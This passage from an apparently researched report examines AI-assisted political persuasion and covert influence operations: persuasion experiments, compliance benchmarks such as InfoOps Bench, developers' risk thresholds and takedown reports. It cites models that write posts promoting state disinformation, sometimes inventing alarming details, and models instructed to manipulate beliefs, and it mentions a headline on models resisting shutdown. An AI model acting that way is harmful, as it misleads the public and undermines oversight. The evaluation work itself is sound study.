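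An operator who posts short comments can't use that advantage. But an operator's staff are probably more like the ordinary recruits than the world champions. Even when its messages were limited to human length and speed, the AI had about twice the effect of the ordinary recruits, which would be a real gain for an operation that held conversations with people.

Operators may also want people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for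 getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Experiments that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how well an operation could mobilise sympathisers.

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whom debaters, canvassers and models had tried to persuade, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Each person had had one conversation, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

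### An audience that is paid to listen

All of these effects are averages over people who had agreed to take part. In most of the experiments, a survey company or website recruited and paid them. Researchers call this forced exposure. Participants could often leave early, and in the 2025 British experiments they could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people don't mind arguing with a chatbot about politics once they have started, but it doesn't show how many would start without payment or read a stranger's post to the end.

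Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real political settings is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). The experiments could overstate or understate the effect of covert posts. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may resist more than readers of a covert post would, but they also pay closer attention.

The experiments also differ in format from the campaigns that developers have disrupted, which mostly published short posts and comments, along with some articles. Goldstein's respondents read at least 151 words, and a typical conversation in the debaters' experiment lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that some covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations, and the chatbot experiments are a much better guide to those. Even the 7-point effect of a 200-word message is probably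 too high an estimate for an operation that leaves one-line comments under news stories.

An operation's total effect depends on two numbers:

people persuaded = people exposed × share of them who change their minds

The experiments measure only how persuasive messages are, not how many people see them. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has concentrated too much on persuasiveness. Exposure varies far more. In the 2025 British experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, 1.7 times the average of 9.4. By contrast, the Rybar-linked user's most successful tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least successful.

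### The cost of persuading one person

Chen and colleagues put the two numbers together in their 2025 study. They estimated what it would cost to get one person to support a policy who otherwise would not have, using chatbots and using video advertisements:

cost per persuaded person = cost of exposing one person / share of exposed people who change their minds

They took the share from their first experiment, in which both methods left about 5 more people in every 100 supporting the policy after about a month.

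For video, campaign professionals said that unskippable YouTube advertisements had cost about $50 per 1,000 showings in the 2024 election, or $0.05 each. Because people pay less attention at home than in a survey, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, because field experiments often find almost no effect from campaign contact and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. The share of viewers persuaded is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the cost per person persuaded is $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

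To measure the cost of finding people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 in advertising, plus about $0.05 to run the model. Dividing the total of $3.68 by 0.05 gives about $74. The researchers also tried offering people $1 to chat, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

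The researchers reduced the video's effect to 1% of its experimental value but left the chatbot's at its full value. The last column below shows the results if both effects are reduced to 14% of their experimental values.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Cost per persuaded person, as published | If both methods keep 14% of their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
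| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The ranking depends almost entirely on this choice. With these figures, the cost for video is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives, so video becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once a little over 2% survives. The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, since somebody who types replies is clearly paying attention, but some discount seems right. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect, and their transcripts suggested that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The published figures therefore don't establish that chatbots persuade people more cheaply than advertisements do.

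The chatbot was also hard to scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would add only 5,500.

Political campaigns can advertise openly, and the study did not estimate what it would cost a covert operation to find people. By the study's figures, a more persuasive chatbot or a higher response rate would lower costs far more than a cheaper model would. The cost per persuaded person among unpaid Meta users would fall from $74 to $49 if the chatbot were 50% more persuasive, which is roughly the lead that newer models had over the video on college fees. It would fall to $37 if twice as many people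 responded to the invitation, but only to $73 if the model cost nothing to run.

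## Tests of models' ability to run influence operations, and developers' risk thresholds

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so developers and outside researchers also use cheaper capability evaluations. A tester gives the model a task, such as writing a post that promotes a false claim. A grader, often another model, marks the responses, and the tester turns the marks into a score, such as the share of requests that produced a usable post. Someone then decides what the score implies about risk, usually by comparing it with a threshold.

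A test may measure whether a model will write propaganda, how good the propaganda is, or whether the model can run a whole operation. A result on one of these doesn't settle the others, since a model that writes very well may refuse nearly every request. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to find out how much help a determined attacker could get. To find out how readily a model complies, researchers have to test it with its refusals in place.

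### Willingness to write propaganda

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces DisElect, a test made up of 2,200 requests about British politics. Half concerned false information about how and when to vote, and half invented or damaging stories about members of Parliament. The requests covered news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts and replies. The researchers used no tricks to get around refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the responses into compliance, refusal, evasive answers and incoherent text, and it identified refusals with 96% accuracy on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

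Only three of the 13 models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. All three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless questions about elections. The oldest models rarely refused, but they often failed to write anything coherent.

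Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks innocuous on its own. For example, a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write a short profile of a left-wing resident of a British town. High compliance is therefore partly due to how ordinary the writing in an influence operation can be.

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 much newer models in July 2026, using claims that outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states were spreading. Their software collects about a million articles and posts a week and extracts claims from them. One model estimates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and many people believed it, and another checks whether it is true. Every week the researchers take 50 harmful claims and use four versions of a request to ask each model for social media content promoting them. Some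 versions are blunt and others come from an invented persona, but none mentions disinformation or the claim's origin.

A small model from the French company Mistral classifies the responses. It checks whether a response contains a post and whether the post repeats the claim as given, makes it more harmful or softens it. Quelle and colleagues count a response as compliant if it repeats the claim or makes it more harmful. The model's compliance labels matched human labels 92% of the time. No members of the public read the posts.

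The table gives results for nine of the 17 models, as percentages of responses. The last two columns come from control tests with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented statements critical of China.

| Model | Wrote a post | Repeated the claim or made it worse | Made it worse | Repeated uncontroversial facts | Repeated statements critical of China |
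|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 13 | 1 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 25 | 1 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 45 | 0 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67 | 62 | 17 | 96 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 64 | 2 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 67 | 16 | 91 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 78 | 10 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 100 | 91 | 62 | 96 | 98 |

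Models from different companies differed much more than big and small models from the same company. Mistral's three models all complied about 90% of the time and often invented details that made a claim more alarming. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it softened the claim 35% of the time and never made it worse. Claude Opus 5 complied 13% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so newer models are not always more cautious.

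Low compliance doesn't necessarily mean that a model can recognise propaganda. Haiku failed to repeat 30% of the uncontroversial facts as given, because it added advice about journalism ethics that the judge counted as softening. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, repeated most uncontroversial facts but only 24% of the statements critical of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of those 200 requests before they reached the model.

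In Musser's cost model, a language model saved money once about 19% of its outputs were usable. If every compliant response counts as usable, only the three Claude models score below that level, and the other 14 would save an operator money. The comparison is rough, because a worker can discard a refusal faster than they can review a post, and an operator might accept a softened claim. An operator needs only one compliant model, so the most compliant models matter more for risk than the average. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, has open weights.

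Quelle and colleagues averaged their scores over all four versions of the request, but an operator could keep using whichever version worked. The direct request worked best across the models. The researchers tested only English and think compliance may be higher in other languages. They describe their results as a measure of how readily a state campaign could use a model, not of any effect on readers.

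### Passing as human

Williams and colleagues also tested the quality of the material by asking people whether a human or an AI had written it. In three experiments between March and June 2024, 2,340 participants in Britain each saw texts from one model mixed with an equal number by human writers. For nine of the 13 models, participants mistook the AI texts for human writing more than half the time. They mistook Llama 3's texts most often, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro's at 59%. They judged two models' texts to be human more often than they did the texts people had written.

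The models did worse on local subjects. Their average score was 44% when Londoners read texts about a changed voting date in London, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about a member of Parliament. Refusals, which are easy to identify as AI, explain some of the difference, but Llama 3 and Gemini also got their lowest scores on the London texts. Forecasters had expected models to help most where operators don't know their targets well, but local knowledge was still a weakness in early 2024.

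Fooling people may have been harder in the test than in real life. Participants were looking for AI text and saw 15 examples from the same model at each stage, so they could learn to recognize its style, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually have no reason to check. But the human texts came from another research team, and professional propagandists might have written more convincing ones. An operation whose text passes as human can still be caught in other ways.

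### Simulating a whole campaign

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated whole campaigns, including the audience. On a mock social network, software agents played operators, ordinary users and a manager who privately guided the operators. Each campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. Gemma 4 31B chose the agents' actions, wrote their posts and judged the effects. Three of the researchers, Schroeder, Cha and Kunst, had also worked on the forecast about AI swarms.

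In the main runs, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated users. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, while another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each user had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude. When a user came across a post, Gemma assessed it, and a formula determined how far the user's score moved:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

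Gemma's assessment supplied the persuasiveness, the direction of the post and the confidence in the reading. The researchers had set the update rate for each attitude in advance. They ran each campaign 13 times, and compared each run with a matched run that had no operators:

lift = change in average score with operators − change in average score without them

The sign is reversed for the campaign against public institutions, so a positive lift always means movement in the direction the operators wanted. The lift was 0.130 points for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects, and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three were statistically reliable. The changes in scores did not always come with more discussion. Near the end of the simulation, about 43% of the users' own posts in the campaign against public institutions were about those institutions, but in the other campaign only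 3% were about Russia and 1% about eating insects.

Olejnik and colleagues say these figures do not estimate real persuasion, and several features of the study support that. Doubling the update rate in the formula would double almost every change in the scores, so the size of the lift depends on a number the researchers chose. Gemma also rated posts it had written. One account in eleven belonged to the operation, and about half of the users interacted with an operator's account, far more than an operation could expect on a large platform. The study also left out platform moderation, which the researchers list as something to add.

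The lift is relative to no campaign, rather than to one run by human staff, so it does not measure uplift from AI either.

The simulation is better evidence that a model can fill many roles in an operation at once. Olejnik and colleagues also ran a version with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators. But the surrounding software controlled which agents could act, which actions they could take and when each phase ended. Gemma did not have to obtain accounts, keep them from being banned or attract real followers, so the results don't show that a model could do all the work of an operation on a real platform.

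### OpenAI's persuasion ratings

Developers have to decide which test results should delay or prevent a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, made persuasion one of four main risks to rate, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. It defined four levels of persuasion risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could reproduce at almost no cost.

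| Rating | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | The model could help biased journalists, election campaigns and scammers |
| High | Someone able to change opinion across a whole country | The model could dramatically affect elections |
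| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests | The model could be used to control states or extract secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. It compared a Medium model to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which is close to what forecasters had predicted for influence operations. So even if the forecasts about cheap propaganda were right, this threshold would have allowed OpenAI to release the models that made it possible.

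GPT-4o narrowly reached OpenAI's Medium risk threshold for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* compares how the model's articles and chatbots and articles by professional writers affected people's opinions on political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's voice Low after a study with more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, both AI effects were within one percentage point of zero.

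The reasoning model o1 was also rated Medium, in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), but on the basis of different tests. In two of them, people judged the writing:

- Human evaluators graded replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A reply from o1 or GPT-4o had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of a better grade than a randomly chosen human reply.
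- People compared short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. A version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o. The version with safeguards refused to write the messages, so OpenAI left it out.

In the other two tests, GPT-4o played the victim. When o1 played a con artist, GPT-4o gave it money in 27% of conversations, but handed over 4% of the total available. The o1 models were also about 20% better than GPT-4o at getting GPT-4o to say a secret word without noticing.

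None of these four tests measured whether a person had changed their mind, although the earlier GPT-4o tests had. The four tests also measured much less than the ability described in the definition of High. OpenAI would have considered o1 clearly superhuman if its replies had ranked above the 95th percentile of human replies on ChangeMyView. But changing opinion across a whole country takes good arguments, an audience and a reputation, and writing better Reddit replies doesn't provide the last two.

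### The decision to drop persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. Its revised framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to severe harm, testers can measure the relevant ability, the harm would be severe, it would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet all five criteria, but did not say which ones it failed.

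OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where digital content came from. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public rules for its models' behaviour), limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations into misuse.

There is a good case for the decision as it applies to influence operations. Testing a model before release can't determine how many followers an operator has or whether a newspaper will print the operator's article, but an investigator can check both later. The ratings also had little practical effect, since GPT-4o and o1 were both rated Medium, which allowed release. When OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels for all risks, it said they had not played an operational part in its work.

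Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. He had considered the category one of the best parts of the first version and said that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thought this did not excuse OpenAI, citing its old definition of Critical. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

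Later evidence strengthens the objection. OpenAI did not rate o1 High partly because the model did not outperform top human writers. By 2026, leading models were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. That would not automatically justify a High rating, for the reasons above, but regular tests should reveal such changes. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but the results no longer feed into a rating that can block a release. Its misuse investigations can't replace persuasion tests, because they only cover people who use its products. The evidence supports giving persuasion scores less weight in judging influence operations, but not ending regular tests.

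### Harmful manipulation as a threshold

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. At this level of ability, a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests, some with human participants.

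Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study in March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use a model with explicit steering, a model without it, or, for comparison, no AI. Afterwards, they measured attitudes again and tested whether participants' behaviour had changed. They studied both how readily a model resorts to manipulation (propensity) and how well the manipulation works (efficacy). Quelle and colleagues, citing the paper by Akbulut and colleagues, report that models instructed to manipulate people could change both beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health.

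Tests of behaviour measure something closer to real harm than grades for Reddit replies do. But Google's threshold depends on how strongly a model can affect people, so it does not cover every way a model could help an influence operation. A model that let an operator publish ten times as many weak comments for the same money would increase efficiency without coming near the threshold. Google called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. It kept harmful manipulation among its misuse risks when it updated the framework that April, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

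OpenAI has also partly brought persuasion back into its policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and names influence operations as an example. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and believes monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

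## How takedown reports are made and what they can show

Takedown reports are the main public record of what operators do with a model after its release. Unlike tests, they describe real campaigns. But nobody who writes a report sees the whole operation, and companies publish only some of the cases they find. So the share of published campaigns that found an audience can be well above or below the share among all campaigns.

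### What developers and platforms see

A model developer sees what the operator typed and what the model wrote back. This can include the plan, a manager's instructions, and drafts that nobody posted. Anthropic points out that it may find an operation while the operator is still building it, whereas a social media company usually finds one when the material is already circulating. But Anthropic can no longer follow an operation once it goes live. To learn where the text went, its investigators search the open web and rely on other companies' data and public reporting.

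Many prompts also look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could also come from an ordinary user, such as translating a text or creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single prompts. An operator who only asks for translations is probably harder to catch than one who pastes in a campaign plan.

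A platform such as Facebook or X sees the accounts, their followers, and the views and reactions each post gets. It may also see that people in Russia manage a page that claims to be a Kenyan news outlet. But it often can't tell whether a model wrote a post, or which one, and operators make this harder by removing familiar signs of AI writing. Someone had removed ChatGPT's long dashes from an article that OpenAI found on a Ghanaian news site, leaving the text garbled.

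Each platform sees only what happens on its own service, so when an operation uses AI, different companies usually hold the evidence of what the model wrote and the evidence of who read it. In 2020 Wanless wrote that knowledge of influence operations came largely from social media companies' data. A more recent discussion published by Lawfare covered how cuts to platforms' integrity teams have made detection harder. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes online safety work as spread across platforms, governments, researchers and civil society groups, none of which can manage it alone.

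### From a lead to a published case

An investigation starts with a lead from the company's own detection systems or from outside. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the operation in Kenya. Outside tips may be skewed towards operations with a wide reach, because somebody has to notice an operation before reporting it. The operation in the Central African Republic received the highest rating in Anthropic's 2026 report, but the one in Kenya received the lowest.

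Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same operator. One person in rural Bangladesh, who produced fake news for supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In the French case, about 70 apparently independent news sites shared one deployment, which tied them all to a single Claude user. Mistakes at this stage change the number of operations a company reports. The same operator can also appear in two companies' reports. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z", so adding the two companies' cases together would count that operator twice.

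Investigators next look for where the operator published the text by searching for exact wording or unusual hashtags, which is how OpenAI found six of the seven Rybar-linked tweets. This works well for short posts copied unchanged, but badly when an editor rewrites the text or somebody reads it aloud. The Bangladeshi operator generated at least 300 false stories for videos and livestreams, and Anthropic found matching videos but could not identify all the channels that carried the material. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found one exact copy of a Telegram post, with about 2,000 views. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, published slightly different versions of the headline, so a count based on exact matches would have left out the agency's readers.

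Investigators work out who is responsible by combining clues in the prompts with public evidence. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country, but told Claude where they worked. Investigators often find only part of the answer. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to an advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

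Finally, the company rates the operation's spread, bans the accounts, and shares the web domains and account names it found with platforms and other developers. A ban cuts off those accounts' access to the model, but the posts stay online until a platform or website removes them. The operator may also come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and had to ban its accounts again a year later (OpenAI, *Operation "Stop News"*, 2025). By then the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

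### How selection distorts the success rate

If a developer stops an operation early, nobody learns how far it would have spread. Anthropic gives early disruption as one reason why most of the material it found had little or no genuine engagement. This explanation is less convincing for some cases, such as the French agency, whose network Anthropic says it disrupted before it could build an audience. Many of the network's fake accounts date from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. It might have found more readers with more time, but its failure up to that point still counts as evidence.

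Early disruption can make influence operations look less successful than they would have been without intervention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 operations would reach the news media if nobody intervened. A developer stops half of all operations before launch, without knowing which would have succeeded. On average it stops five of the ten, so only five of the 100 operations reach the news. The apparent success rate is 5%, half the 10% rate without intervention.

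Now suppose the developer publishes only its ten most notable cases, the five that reached the news and five others. Half of these succeeded, which is five times the true rate. The same set of operations can therefore make influence campaigns look much less or much more successful than they are.

| Operations counted (invented numbers) | Reached the news | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, if nobody intervenes | 10 | 10% |
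| All 100, after the developer stops half before launch | 5 | 5% |
| The 50 that launched | 5 | 10% |
| The 10 that the developer publishes | 5 | 50% |

Counting only the operations that launched gives the right answer here only because the developer stopped operations at random. If the developer noticed the most ambitious ones sooner and stopped eight of the ten, two of the 50 launched operations would reach the news, or 4%. To correct a real set of takedown reports, we would need to know how many operations the company found, when it stopped each one, and how it chose which ones to report publicly.

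Companies select which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the ones it published in 2026 as its "most notable and novel" and says they are not typical misuse. But an operation can be notable without reaching many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose social media posts got few views, and says the case matters mainly because of the elaborate institution the operators had built. Publishing notable cases therefore probably raises the apparent success rate by less than in the example.

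Missed evidence has the opposite effect, making operations look less successful than they were. If investigators in the example failed to recognise two of the five news stories because editors had rewritten them, only three of the ten published operations would appear successful. Posts also disappear before anyone can count them. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Sanae Takaichi within days, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably found only part of the campaign.

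Operations that use only open-weight or rival models don't appear in a developer's records, and it's unclear whether these missing operations are more or less successful than the ones developers catch. They may include some of the best-funded operations, because a state with its own computers and technical staff can avoid American models more easily than a small marketing firm can. But well-funded operations don't always attract readers, and some Chinese operators with access to local models have used ChatGPT anyway.

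### Operators' claims about their own success

Operators often ask a chatbot to polish reports for their superiors, which gives developers details of staffing and tactics that outsiders rarely see. The operators have a reason to exaggerate, since their superiors may decide their budgets. Firms that sell influence have a similar reason to impress clients. The builders of the Malaysian platform had a dashboard that credited their fake accounts with millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

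Some claims can be checked. The report on the Takaichi campaign named an unusual Japanese hashtag, and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it from late October 2025, when the campaign had reportedly started. So the campaign was real, but it had hardly any audience. None of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views. Claims about private threats or false complaints to platforms are much harder to check, and OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove everything the user had written.

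In another report, the same user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments. This admission of a success rate below 0.3% deserves more trust than a boast would, because the user had little reason to understate the rate. The rate of genuine interest may be even lower, because some of the shares and comments could have come from the operation's own accounts.

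Some of the operators' boasts may be true. NPR reported that the operators of campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026 claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI found that the campaigns aimed at established news outlets did appear to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

### What companies gain from their reports

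A developer benefits when people believe that it catches misuse quickly and that its product did little harm, so it has reason to emphasise operators who had few readers. But a company can also benefit from making a threat look important if the threat supports a policy it wants.

The campaign against American data centres raises this second concern. AI companies need data centres, and OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), presented opposition to them partly as something a covert Chinese campaign tried to stoke. A related network had also attacked OpenAI with false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. In a statement the same day, *Moolenaar* (2026), the US House Select Committee on China accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*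 (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that Republicans and supporters of AI would cite the findings in claims of foreign meddling. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's reach. It gave the activity the lowest possible rating and acknowledged that concerns about electricity prices were legitimate. Its interest more likely affected which cases it published and how it explained their importance. Readers can therefore trust the specific evidence, such as view counts and matching posts, more than a company's account of why a case matters.

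### The Breakout Scale as a measuring instrument

The best argument for the Breakout Scale is still Nimmo's, that investigators can apply it at once, using evidence that others can check. Of the six frameworks that EU DisinfoLab compared, only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index gave clear instructions for measuring impact. The Breakout Scale was also the only one that took into account how many distinct communities the material had reached, which makes it harder to inflate a campaign's rating with purchased views. The scale also gives companies a common way to describe their cases.

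Companies don't always apply the scale consistently. Anthropic assigned Category Two to an Iranian exile group that spread its material through its own television, radio and social media channels. It rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's definition, activity on several platforms is Category Two unless it has also reached several communities.

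OpenAI has also described Category Three in two ways. In February 2026 it defined the category as multiple communities on multiple platforms. In August it described the category as multiple platforms with "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". An operation on multiple platforms with real followers in only one community would meet the August description but not the February one.

A few placed articles can raise an operation with a small social media following to Category Four, as the campaign for the alleged cult leader in Argentina showed. Treating such articles as a warning makes sense because a news site can make a false story seem credible and bring it to people who would never follow a fake account.

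The top of the scale has similar problems. A call for violence is enough for Category Six, even if nobody acts on it. An official denial can also count as impact because it brings the story to new people, though many of them may learn only that the story is false. This matters for Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI rated Category Five. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that officials denied some of the operation's claims. Much of what the operation's research centre published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know that Russians were running the centre.

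The companies also rate their own cases. Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, and his experience should help the company apply the scale properly, but a second rating by an outsider would be more convincing. Outsiders could do this if companies published enough links, dates and view counts for each case.

Even a perfect rating would not measure uplift, but evidence of low reach can set an upper limit on it. If an operation that used AI reached 500 people, AI cannot have added more than 500. This reasoning supports the conclusion of OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), that the company's services had apparently not meaningfully increased the reach or engagement of five campaigns. It holds only if investigators found most of the audience, and only for the period before the ban. High reach doesn't show how much AI helped, because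 if an operation reached a million people, AI may have added nearly all of them or none.

### Proposed alternatives

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations?*, criticise measures of reach in general, arguing that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what people would have done without the operation. They cite a review of 49 field experiments which found that, on average, campaign contact had almost no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. They also note that a message with a small audience can matter if it reaches people who are already close to acting.

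This is a better definition of influence, but investigators can rarely apply it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that even among academic papers on the effects of generative AI, only nine of 86 claimed to measure impact, and all nine used surveys or one-off laboratory experiments.

EU DisinfoLab's Impact-Risk Index is more practical. It scores individual false stories using views, engagement, languages, media coverage and other indicators, so it reflects differences in audience size that the Breakout Scale leaves out. But it relies heavily on numbers that operators can inflate. Its latest version also counts AI personas as amplifying a story's impact. Because using them raises the score, we can't use the score to judge whether AI helped the operation.

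Neither approach suits operations that work through private relationships. The Iranian exile group used Claude to imitate a real activist and talk to his contacts. This could affect those people deeply without spreading further. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would cover individual conversations with AI and how far an operation has become part of a community. The paper quotes Anthropic's April 2025 call for such measures, although Anthropic still used the Breakout Scale in September 2026. The framework is also meant to assess how much AI helped an operation.

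## OpenAI's reports: how far the disrupted campaigns spread

OpenAI described five campaigns in its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, and rated none above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo told NPR that all five operators had mixed AI-generated text with human work (Michigan Public, 2024). An Israeli operation, for example, used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent biographies for its fake accounts. Nimmo thought AI had helped the operators produce more and translate better, but had not solved their main problem, distribution. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, warned against reading too much into the report. Five campaigns from ChatGPT's first 18 months were limited evidence of what operators might manage with practice.

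In February 2025 OpenAI reported on two more operations, which it called Peer Review and Sponsored Discontent. Both appeared to come from China. In June it added six more cases, including Sneer Review, High Five and Uncle Spam. The Russian operation Stop News, which returned that autumn, also made advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI (2025) thought this combination was consistent with a commercial firm that ran covert campaigns alongside ordinary advertising.

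By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations, according to Bot Mutiny. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few rose above Category Two. The table compares the first report with the operations OpenAI described in February, June, August and October 2026.

| Operation | Apparent origin | What operators used ChatGPT for | Observed response | Category |
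|---|---|---|---|---|
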